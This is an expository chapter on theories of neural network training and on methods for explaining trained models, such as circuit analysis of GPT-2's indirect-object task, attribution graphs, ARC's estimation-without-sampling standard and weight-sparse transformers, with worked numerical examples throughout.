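A scaling law relates the settings of a training run to its result without describing what happens during training. Theories of training are meant to explain that process, and the most complete of them applies to extremely wide networks.

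How much a small training step on one input changes a network's output for another input depends on a quantity called the kernel. For each weight, the slope of the output for the first input is multiplied by the slope of the output for the second. The kernel is the sum of these products over all the weights.

The two-weight neuron from earlier is an example. While its ReLU is passing values through, the slopes of its output with respect to its weights are its inputs. The kernel of the training input (3, 1) with itself is therefore 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, and its kernel with (1, 2) is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. So training changes the output for (1, 2) half as much as the output for (3, 1). Starting from weights of 0.1 and 0.2, both outputs are 0.5. Training raises the first by 0.5 to reach the target of 1, so the second should rise by 0.25 to 0.75, which is exactly the value it reached.

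In most networks this calculation soon becomes inaccurate, because the slopes change as the weights change. But Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that the kernel stays fixed throughout training if the layers are infinitely wide and the weights are scaled in a certain way. Anyone who knows the kernel can then calculate the trained network's outputs without training it. In terms of the four tests, this is a rare case of prediction without running the model.

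The drawback is that, with so many weights, each one needs to move only a tiny distance, so the hidden neurons continue to compute nearly the same random features they started with. Researchers call this lazy training, as opposed to rich training or feature learning, in which the hidden neurons learn new features.

The scale of a network's starting weights can determine how much the network changes inside during training. Suppose a network is a chain of two weights whose output is their product, and training must raise the output by 1. If both weights start at 10, the output must rise from 100 to 101, and each weight grows by about half a per cent, to 10.05. If both start at 0.1, the output must rise from 0.01 to 1.01, and each weight grows about tenfold, to 1.005.

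A lazy network can't learn a curve detector or a wheel detector, so the theory leaves out what interpretability researchers study. Lazy networks also perform somewhat worse. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) computed the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network and used it to classify small photographs. It got 77% right, about six percentage points less than a comparable finite network that could learn its own features.

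An infinitely wide network can still learn features instead of being lazy. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2021), Yang and Hu found a different scaling under which the features keep changing however wide the layers become. This scaling is the basis of the method, mentioned earlier, for reusing a narrow network's step size in a wider one. But the mathematics is much harder when features change, and no one has a formula for the features a large language model will learn.

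### Which patterns a network learns first

Theorists can follow feature learning exactly in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity. Such a network can compute only weighted sums, yet its training has stages, because the weights in different layers multiply one another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out the case of two layers in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019). The training data break down into separate patterns, each with a strength s that reflects how much of the data it accounts for. If u is how much of a pattern the network has learned so far, then, with suitable units of time,

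du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Learning is slow when u is tiny, speeds up as u grows, and levels off as u approaches s, so the network seems to learn each pattern rather suddenly after a long wait. If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at u = 0.001, the network has half-learned the stronger one at time 1.04 and the weaker one at time 3.45.

In data about living things, the strong patterns are the broad distinctions, so a network separates plants from animals before birds from fish, in roughly the same order as children. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) reports a related order in ordinary nonlinear networks. Early in training, a language model's predictions resemble those based on single-token frequencies, and later those based on the frequencies of token pairs.

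Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, but not always. Small networks trained on modular addition can memorise their examples long before they find a general rule. The theory is also hard to apply to real text, because using the equation requires knowing the patterns in the data and their strengths, and nobody knows these for trillions of tokens.

### Singular learning theory

Many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same outputs, and Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses this fact to measure complexity. Near a good solution, the volume of weights that raise the loss by at most ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. A low λ means the solution is less complex, and more of the weights around it perform almost as well.

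If a network has a single weight w and its loss is w², a tolerance of 0.0001 allows w to lie anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the same tolerance allows anything between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide, and λ is 1/4. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is always d/2, so counting parameters is enough to measure complexity. In a neural network many changes to the weights cancel out or have no effect, so λ is usually lower, and two solutions in the same network can have different values.

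This matters because of a trade-off. For a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weights, the preferred solution after n examples is approximately the one that minimises

nL + λ ln n

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a λ that is 50 higher. After 10,000 examples, the complex solution's loss term is 100 lower but its λ term is 461 higher, so the learner favors the simple solution. After 100,000 examples, the loss term is 1,000 lower and the λ term is 576 higher, so the learner favors the complex one. The theory thus predicts abrupt changes in what a model has learned as data accumulate.

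In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues looked for such changes in transformers by estimating λ throughout the training of a small language model. The model learned in stages, first common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, then how to continue a sequence by copying from earlier in the text.

That is encouraging, but gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner, and a result proved for one may not hold for the other. Researchers can only estimate λ in a network of realistic size, by sampling weights around the trained ones. λ is also a single number. It may show when something changed, but Hoogland and colleagues had to look at the model's behaviour and attention heads to find out that the change was a copying mechanism.

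### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues draw on most of these strands to argue for a physics-like theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. They argue that the obstacle is the complexity of training rather than a lack of data, because researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value in a training run, a level of access that few other sciences have.

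One example of a simple law is the edge of stability. It concerns the sharpness of the loss, which is how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. Gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped loss becomes unstable when the sharpness exceeds 2 divided by the step size, because each step then overshoots the bottom by more than the last. For the two-weight neuron, the sharpness is 20, so any step size above 0.1 makes the error grow. When researchers train real networks with full gradient descent, the sharpness tends to rise to this limit and then hover there while the loss continues to fall. The law is easy to test and holds across many architectures.

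It is less certain whether such laws will add up to one theory. Simon and colleagues want the theory to proceed from first principles, but many of its best results, including the scaling laws, are still formulas fitted to experiments. The hardest problem is probably the data. Physics has compact descriptions of the forces on an object, but much of how a network changes during training depends on the training text, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet found a simple description of that text.

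A successful general theory of how networks learn would contribute less to a detailed understanding of them than one might hope, because its proponents expect it to break down for many small or handcrafted networks. Those are the networks that interpretability researchers have explained best.

### Neural collapse

Some general results describe the representation a network ends up with rather than how it gets there. The most precise is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They kept training image classifiers well after the networks got every training image right. In the last layer before the output, the representations of images in the same class moved towards their average, and the class averages spread out until they were equally far from one another. The pattern appeared in three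 families of convolutional network and on seven image datasets.

A short calculation gives the angle between the averages. Measure each class average from the average of all the classes, and scale the resulting arrows to length 1. With K classes there are K arrows, and they add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is also zero, and it consists of K terms equal to 1, one for each arrow with itself, plus K(K − 1) terms equal to c, the cosine of the angle between any two. So K + K(K − 1)c = 0, which gives

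c = −1/(K − 1)

For two classes the cosine is −1, so the arrows point in opposite directions. For ten classes it is −1/9, an angle of about 96.4 degrees, and no arrangement of ten arrows could keep every pair further apart than that.

Neural collapse is about as good an example of general understanding as any so far. Someone who knows only that a network has learned ten equally common classes can predict the geometry of its last layer to within a small error. But the conditions are strict, and language models break most of them. Their "classes" are the possible next tokens, some of which are vastly more common than others, and the same text can have several reasonable continuations. Language models also have too few dimensions. Equally spaced directions for K classes require K − 1 dimensions, but vocabularies often have 100,000 tokens or more, while a model like Marin has 6,144 dimensions.

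Neural collapse also doesn't explain how a network recognises anything. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, found the same collapse in networks that had memorised random labels for their training images. A researcher who saw only the final geometry couldn't tell these networks from ones that had learned to recognise dogs.

### The linear representation hypothesis

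Language model researchers rely on a looser idea, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network represents a feature as a direction, and the strength of the feature as the distance along that direction. The activations at one point in the network would then be approximately a sum:

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction for one feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is present in the current input. Sparse autoencoders assume a sum of this form. We have good reason to expect it in a transformer, because every layer begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, and a weighted sum can pick out a direction in one step.

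In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), Park, Choe and Veitch point out that people use "linear representation hypothesis" for different claims. Some mean that a probe can read a feature with a weighted sum of the activations, and others that adding a direction to the activations changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The directions for reading and steering need not be the same. Suppose a network writes one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). To read the first without interference from the second, a probe must use weights proportional to (1, −0.75), because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. These weights point about 37 degrees away from the direction in which the network writes the feature. Park and colleagues show how to measure angles so that the two directions match, and they found support for this in Llama 2.

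The strictest form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a single direction, is false. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found that several language models place the days of the week around a circle. A line from Monday to Sunday would put those two neighbouring days furthest apart, whereas a circle spaces all seven days evenly. Moving the activations around the circle changed the models' answers to questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Models similarly place numbers on a helix.

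*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model tracks how many characters it has written on the current line and represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. Attention heads twist this curve against a similar one for the line width to detect when the count is close to the width. A sparse autoencoder splits the curve into separate features, each covering a range of counts, so a researcher who looked at the features one by one could miss the curve.

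These cases require a small change to the hypothesis. A feature can occupy a few dimensions rather than one direction, but it is still linearly readable. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in a flat plane, and a probe with one set of weights per day can tell Monday from Tuesday. Weighted sums can read even the intricate belief-state patterns that small transformers develop on artificial data.

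In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat a list of tokens. Some of the networks stored the tokens at different magnitudes rather than in different directions, much as 7.3 stores a 7 and a 3 in a single number. To extract the 3, a reader has to identify the 7 and subtract it first, which a weighted sum can't do. The networks were tiny and the task was artificial, so this is weak evidence about large language models, but it shows that gradient descent can find solutions that a search for directions would miss.

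### Same laws, different contents

A model's average loss barely changes when it learns one rare fact, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a fact matters for one token in a million, and learning it raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 90%. The loss at that token falls by 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.0000022. Two models whose average losses are within 0.001 of each other could differ by more than 400 such facts, and even a perfect prediction of both losses would not identify which facts either model had learned.

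The results about representation have the same gap. The linear hypothesis suggests what a feature should look like, but researchers still have to find the features and their directions separately in each model. The model that completed the Colosseum sentence with "Rome" would follow the same scaling law, and could fit the linear hypothesis, whether it retrieved the city in an early or late layer, and whether it had stored the fact or inferred it from the Italian-sounding name.

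## What it takes to explain one trained model

To find out how a model reached an answer, researchers have to study that particular model, and they usually start with one narrow task.

### A circuit analysis, step by step

The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object.

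Wang and colleagues first turned the task into a score. A language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every possible next word. If one word's logit is higher than another's by d, the model makes the first word e^d times as likely as the second. The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 on sentences of this kind, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

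Next they made altered prompts with three different names in each, so that no name occurred twice and nothing in the sentence favoured one answer. They then ran the model on an original prompt but replaced one head's activations with those from an altered prompt. If the score fell, the model had been using something that head carried. Unlike the Colosseum patch, which added information, this one removes information to see what stops working.

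Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a large direct effect on the right answer. Wang and colleagues looked for the earlier heads that those three relied on, patched again, and worked backwards towards the input. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads.

They then had to work out what each head does. Their account, slightly simplified, has three steps. Some early heads respond to a name that has already appeared, here "John". Heads in the middle layers carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it stops later heads from attending to "John". The three late heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The researchers checked these roles separately, for instance by testing whether the late heads raise the logit of whatever name they attend to.

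Finally, they replaced the activations of every head outside the circuit with averages from the altered prompts, and the score was 87% of the full model's. They left the MLP layers in place, so their account covers how the model moves names around but little of what the neurons in those layers contribute.

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a long time, so researchers have automated the search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a program called ACDC, which goes through the connections between a model's heads and MLP blocks and deletes any that change the model's output by less than a chosen threshold when patched. In the largest model studied, ACDC kept about 2.8% of 80,581 connections. A person still has to work out what the remaining parts do.

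### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness is how far a circuit reproduces what the full model does. Researchers often measure it on a scale that runs from a fully ablated model to the intact one:

faithfulness = (circuit score − ablated score) / (full score − ablated score)

Suppose the full model scores 3.5 on the names task, the circuit alone scores 3.0, and the fully ablated model, with the circuit removed along with everything else, scores 0.5. The faithfulness is (3.0 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.83. It can exceed 1 if the circuit outperforms the full model, and can be negative if the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model.

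An average can hide large errors. If the full model scores 3 on each of two prompts while the circuit scores 6 on one and 0 on the other, both average 3. The circuit then has a faithfulness of 1 even though it matches the model on neither prompt.

The result also depends on which connections the researchers leave active. Some studies keep all the outgoing connections of every head in the circuit, including those rejected during the search. Makou and colleagues measured the effect of this choice on a small core of connections in their largest model. The model got about 12% of the answers right with only the core connections active, and its accuracy rose by 85 percentage points when all the outgoing connections of the same heads were active.

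A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model would use for the task, even parts that matter only when others fail. To test completeness, researchers remove the same parts from the circuit and the full model, and check that the two still behave alike. When Wang and colleagues removed all three late heads from GPT-2 small, the score fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A circuit without these backup heads might be faithful to the intact model, but it would fail at the task once the three heads were removed, unlike the full model.

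A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. Removing parts one at a time is a poor test of this, because a backup head looks useless as long as the main heads work. Wang and colleagues therefore looked, for each head, for a set of other heads whose removal made it matter. Makou and colleagues use "minimality" to mean the share of the model's connections that the circuit keeps, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

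By these standards, the names circuit is good but unfinished. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of attention heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and they found some with quite different effects on the two.

### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are difficult to use as units of explanation because one head can serve several functions. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

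The method relies on a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder. The transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output using a few active features, so it can replace the layer.

For a given prompt, the researchers record which features are active, hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt, and add a correction for the transcoder's errors. The stand-in model then gives exactly the same output as the original. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a constant. A program can therefore draw a graph with features as points and effects as lines between them, and remove the weak effects. People then label the features and group similar ones together.

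In one example, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Under the four tests, this is a successful prediction of an intervention's effect, and it also explains why the model gave one city rather than another.

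Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this does not mean that they can explain a quarter of the model's behaviour. Even a successful graph covers only part of what happened on one prompt. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to a particular word. The correction terms stand for unexplained computation.

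### Why "loss recovered" can flatter

An explanation made of features is limited by how well those features preserve what the model computes. To check a sparse autoencoder, researchers put its reconstructed activations back into the model and measure the next-token loss. They often report the result as "loss recovered", which works like faithfulness. A value of 0% means the loss is the same as when the original activations are replaced with zeros, and 100% means it matches the intact model's loss.

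*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argued in 2024 that this scale makes results look much better than they are. A reply there gives an example in which the intact model has a loss of 2, the model with zeroed activations has a loss of 13, and the model with the autoencoder inserted has a loss of 3. The loss recovered is (13 − 3) / (13 − 2), or 91%. But a model with a loss of 13 is guessing almost at random, so nearly anything would score well by comparison.

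Bushnaq suggested converting the damage into training compute. Under the scaling law from the previous section, with the best split between model size and data, the part of the loss above the floor E shrinks in proportion to C^−0.154, where C is the amount of computation. With E at 1.69, the intact model in the example is 0.31 above the floor and the damaged one is 1.31 above it, or 4.2 times as far. By this formula, training a model as bad as the damaged one would take about 1/12,000 of the computation used for the intact one. The exact factor depends heavily on the fitted constants, but a model with 91% of the loss recovered can clearly be only as good as one trained with a tiny fraction of the compute.

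The best result Bushnaq knew of in 2024 was OpenAI's sparse autoencoder for GPT-4, which had 16 million entries. With the autoencoder inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute, a figure that *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also gives. Bushnaq guessed that most other autoencoders would score between 1% and 10%, or worse. These figures are for one autoencoder in one layer, and a circuit that spans several layers would need several autoencoders.

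The conversion also has problems. Researchers who replied to Bushnaq agreed with the main point, but said that it is hard to find the right scaling curve for a given model, and that an autoencoder can be useful even if it loses a lot of performance. A perfect score would not prove much either, because the model's own neurons reconstruct its activations perfectly, and researchers were looking for an alternative to neurons.

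### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, holds explanations to a stricter standard. Researchers usually estimate how often a model is right by running it on random inputs and counting the correct answers. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes that, given a network's weights and a good explanation of the network, an algorithm should be able to estimate its average behaviour without sampling, at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

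The algorithm must not assume that inputs it hasn't checked behave like the ones it has. Suppose a crude analysis suggests that a network's average output over all 2^n possible inputs is 0, but the network outputs 1 on the first 100 inputs tried. Someone sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. Under ARC's rule, the estimate can rise only to 100/2^n, because nobody has found a reason in the network's structure for the other inputs to produce the same output. If the network does always output 1, the explanation has to show why from that structure.

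ARC wants such estimates mainly for events too rare to turn up in a sample. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, it happens on average once in 10^18 inputs, and sampling would need around 10^18 runs to detect it. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the three estimates.

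ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks for testing this standard. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of the three models that ARC describes has 10 weights and two neurons, and reads two numbers. An idealised version, with every weight set to 1 or −1, shows how it works. If the numbers are 3 and then 1, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number, and 0 and 2 after the second. In general, one neuron ends up with the second number minus the first, and the other with the first minus the second, except that a negative result becomes zero. The output then gives the position of the smaller number, which in this example is the second.

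In the trained network, two quantities that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000, so the network makes mistakes only when its two input numbers are almost the same. ARC used this difference to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also asks how much of the network's success remains a coincidence after the explanation. It counts roughly one bit for every yes-or-no fact that the analysis takes from the weights. For the 10-weight network, that comes to 14 bits for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons between them, and about 22 for two near-equalities, or about 40 in all. An explanation is full if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights, and 40 plausibly meets this standard. The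 analysis works by checking each region of inputs in which the network behaves linearly, which wouldn't adequately explain a much deeper network because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC says it understands this network more or less fully, after using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases.

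ARC does not fully understand the third network, which has 432 weights and 16 neurons. The network reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Some neurons have clear roles. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others work with maximums that exclude a different number. ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand on this principle, and it was right 99% of the time. But 11 of the trained network's 16 neurons are harder to analyze, most of them because they have too many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in the handmade network.

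One run of this network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second. Those runs would typically estimate the network's accuracy to within √(0.953 × 0.047 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. Nobody at ARC could produce an equally good estimate from the weights with the same amount of arithmetic. In August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described this as surprisingly difficult for models of this size.

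ARC has done better with untrained networks, whose weights are random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, describes a method that starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. But it ignores the finer details of the distribution, and training can make those details important. It also breaks down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve on it.

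The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), conjectures that estimates of this kind can match any other procedure if the algorithm is also given information about how training selected the weights. If so, someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. ARC is a long way from showing this for trained networks. One ARC researcher writes that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe the structure in a network's weights in a form that an estimate can use.

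Even a full explanation might not give people much insight. ARC expects that it could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, because it is meant for an algorithm. It could pass the test of predicting behaviour without running the model, but a person could not use it the way they can use the three steps of the names circuit. But people can learn a good deal about a network without meeting ARC's standard, as the 432-weight network shows, though they then have no measure of how much the unexplained neurons matter.

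### Whether a model has only one correct explanation

Identifiability is whether the evidence singles out one explanation. Even a tiny network can have more than one explanation that fits. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, that are each 0 or 1. One neuron computes ReLU(a + b) and another computes ReLU(a + b − 1). The output is the first neuron's value minus twice the second's, and any output above zero counts as "yes", so the output is "yes" when exactly one input is 1.

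On one reading, the first neuron detects that at least one input is on, the second detects that both are, and the network outputs "yes" for "at least one but not both". On another, the first neuron counts the inputs that are on, the second signals a carry, and the network subtracts two for the carry and outputs "yes" if anything is left. The readings differ on whether the first neuron represents a yes-or-no fact or a number. Swapping either neuron's activation between runs doesn't show which is right, because both readings predict the same "yes" or "no" every time. Only the exact size of the output could distinguish them.

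In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in small networks trained on logical functions, where they could list every candidate explanation. They tried both of the usual strategies, which are to find a circuit and then interpret it, or to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. According to a summary by Makou and colleagues, several circuits had no errors, each circuit had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms fitted the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

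Logical functions have very few possible inputs, so there are few chances to prove an explanation wrong. A language model has vastly more inputs, which should rule out many rival explanations, but it also has far more parts that could be combined into new ones. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger in a large model.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) reached a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* about causal abstraction, a formal standard for saying that a network implements an algorithm. Researchers look for a map that matches each variable in the algorithm, such as "the name that occurs twice" in the names task, to something in the network's activations. The network meets the standard if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as making the matching change in the network.

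Researchers usually allow only linear maps, in which each variable corresponds to one or a few directions. Sutter and colleagues proved that without some such limit, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm. They also found maps that gave 100% agreement between an algorithm for the names task and language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. This is possible because a random network's activations retain information about the input, and a powerful enough map can do the remaining computation.

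A claim that a network implements an algorithm depends on another claim about how the network encodes its variables. The linear representation hypothesis is therefore an assumption behind many explanations as well as a finding about networks. But some networks use curves or differences in magnitude, as the previous section described, so researchers need to allow some non-linear maps without allowing all of them. They have not agreed on which ones to allow.

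The difficulty may also come from the network rather than the tests. Bushnaq imagines a model that represents 1,000 animals within a space of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the size direction, which the model also uses for houses. The elephant circuits are simple when described in terms of animals but involve 50 connections when described in terms of attributes, while the size circuits are simple in terms of attributes but involve up to 1,000 connections in terms of animals. One reader objected that the attributes are the real units, since an elephant in this model is just a combination of them. Bushnaq answered that this would still leave the elephant circuits unreadable. If real models work like this, an explanation may have to use different features for different circuits, even within one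 layer.

### When the circuit changes with the prompts

A circuit study normally averages over many prompts and reports one circuit for the whole task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether such a circuit is necessarily a single mechanism. They mixed two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit found for arithmetic alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the one found for boxes alone had 0.12 on arithmetic, so neither worked on the other task. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, as good as or better than the separate circuits. Nearly all its connections were also in one or both of those circuits. High faithfulness therefore does not show that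 a circuit is a single mechanism.

They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks (the names task, for example, could involve two people or three) and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. For 136 pairs of variants, they tested each circuit on the other variant's prompts and measured the two circuits' overlap, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either.

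| Does each circuit work on the other variant? | Pairs | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, in both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| In one direction only | 86 | 0.55 |
| In neither direction | 7 | 0.45 |

In one of the models, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about that object but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. A researcher who had tested only the first kind of prompt would have greatly overestimated how much they had explained.

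The overlap figures are less informative than they look. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.54 share about 70% of their connections, and two with an overlap of 0.45 share about 62%. Circuits that worked in both directions overlapped no more than circuits that worked in only one.

Makou and colleagues give another reason to distrust overlap. In their copying task, a model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to output D. They changed only how common the words were in the training text. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, using five conditions per model and three runs per condition.

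Most of the differences that made the circuits seem to specialise in common or rare words disappeared when the run was repeated with a fresh sample of words. Of the connections that appeared in only one condition, 87% to 93%, depending on the model, turned up in just one of that condition's three runs. Of the connections shared by all five conditions, 57% to 82% turned up in all three runs.

Adding the connections specific to one condition to the shared core raised accuracy on that condition, and raised it 81% to 97% as much on the others. In the four larger models, activations swapped between conditions also carried the right answer at least 94% of the time. Makou and colleagues conclude that the model has one copying mechanism with many interchangeable connections, and that the search program picks a slightly different set each time. In those four models, connections present in at least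 three of the five conditions recovered about 99% or more of the full circuits' performance.

To check that their methods could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or from a memorised table, depending on the first token. They confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different parts of the model. This time, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule.

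Different circuits may be the same mechanism described in too much detail, in which case they wouldn't be evidence of different explanations. In Marr's terms, they would share an algorithm but differ in implementation, so a list of individual connections would be the wrong level for comparing them.

Some of Rai and colleagues' results stand despite the reply, because they tested whether circuits work on other prompts as well as whether they overlap. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are still good evidence of different mechanisms, but the 86 that failed in only one direction are weaker evidence. Makou and colleagues also found that circuits worked better in one direction than the other, even though they saw no sign of a second mechanism. In their largest model, circuits for rarer words got 92% of more common words right, while circuits for more common words got only 72% of rarer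 words right. They attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger. Size can't explain Rai and colleagues' one-way failures, because they compared circuits of equal size, but one-way failure is still not enough to show that a model is using a different mechanism.

The analysis can also be too coarse. Both studies treat a whole attention head or MLP block as a single unit, and Makou and colleagues make a single decision about each connection for all word positions. If the model handled rare words with different features inside the same head, their method would not detect it.

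### Training a model to be explained

Much of the difficulty so far comes from dense connections. In an ordinary network, nearly every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, which is a large part of why ARC could not explain a model with 432 weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with almost all their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few places.

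They tested these models on simple choices in Python code, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts as they could while keeping performance at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar pretraining loss.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. A person can check the handful of weights behind each step, so far fewer rival explanations could fit this circuit than one with several thousand connections.

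Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They had trouble making the sparse models much larger while keeping them readable, and their explanations of more complicated behaviour were only partial.

A sparse model is also a different network from the one people use. Its quotation-mark circuit proves that a transformer can do the task in a few simple steps, but an ordinary transformer with the same outputs may do it another way, or in several ways at once. Gao and colleagues began to address this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between them. In early experiments, changing a feature in the sparse model and translating that change to the dense model altered the dense model's behaviour in the expected direction. This is some evidence that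 the two models represent the feature in corresponding ways, but it doesn't establish that the dense model goes through the same steps. After Sutter and colleagues' result, any claim that it does also depends on how much of the match the maps themselves create.

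## When two networks can be said to share a mechanism

Wang, Variengien and colleagues found the names circuit in one trained model, GPT-2 small. Whether we can learn about other models from their work depends on the universality hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues stated in 2020: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" reports curve detectors in four convolutional architectures. It also reports neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, and some of these low-level features reappeared in networks trained on a different collection of photographs. The paper calls this evidence anecdotal and explains how a match could mislead. A neuron that detects fur and a neuron that detects a dog's body respond to many of the same photographs, but they do different jobs. A convincing test would have to show that the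 same feature recurs in many models and that similar weights connect it to similar neighbours in each.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image networks with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. All four got between 58.6% and 58.9% of test images right. The researchers then matched each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activations correlated best with its own across the test images. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst had correlations of about 0.3. So some features appeared in both networks and others in only one.

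Li and colleagues suggested that some of the poor matches arose because networks divided the same work differently among their neurons. One network might use six neurons for faces and another five, which leaves one neuron without a partner even though both networks represent faces. They found that groups of neurons in different networks tended to cover the same small set of directions, but the individual neurons within a group did not correspond.

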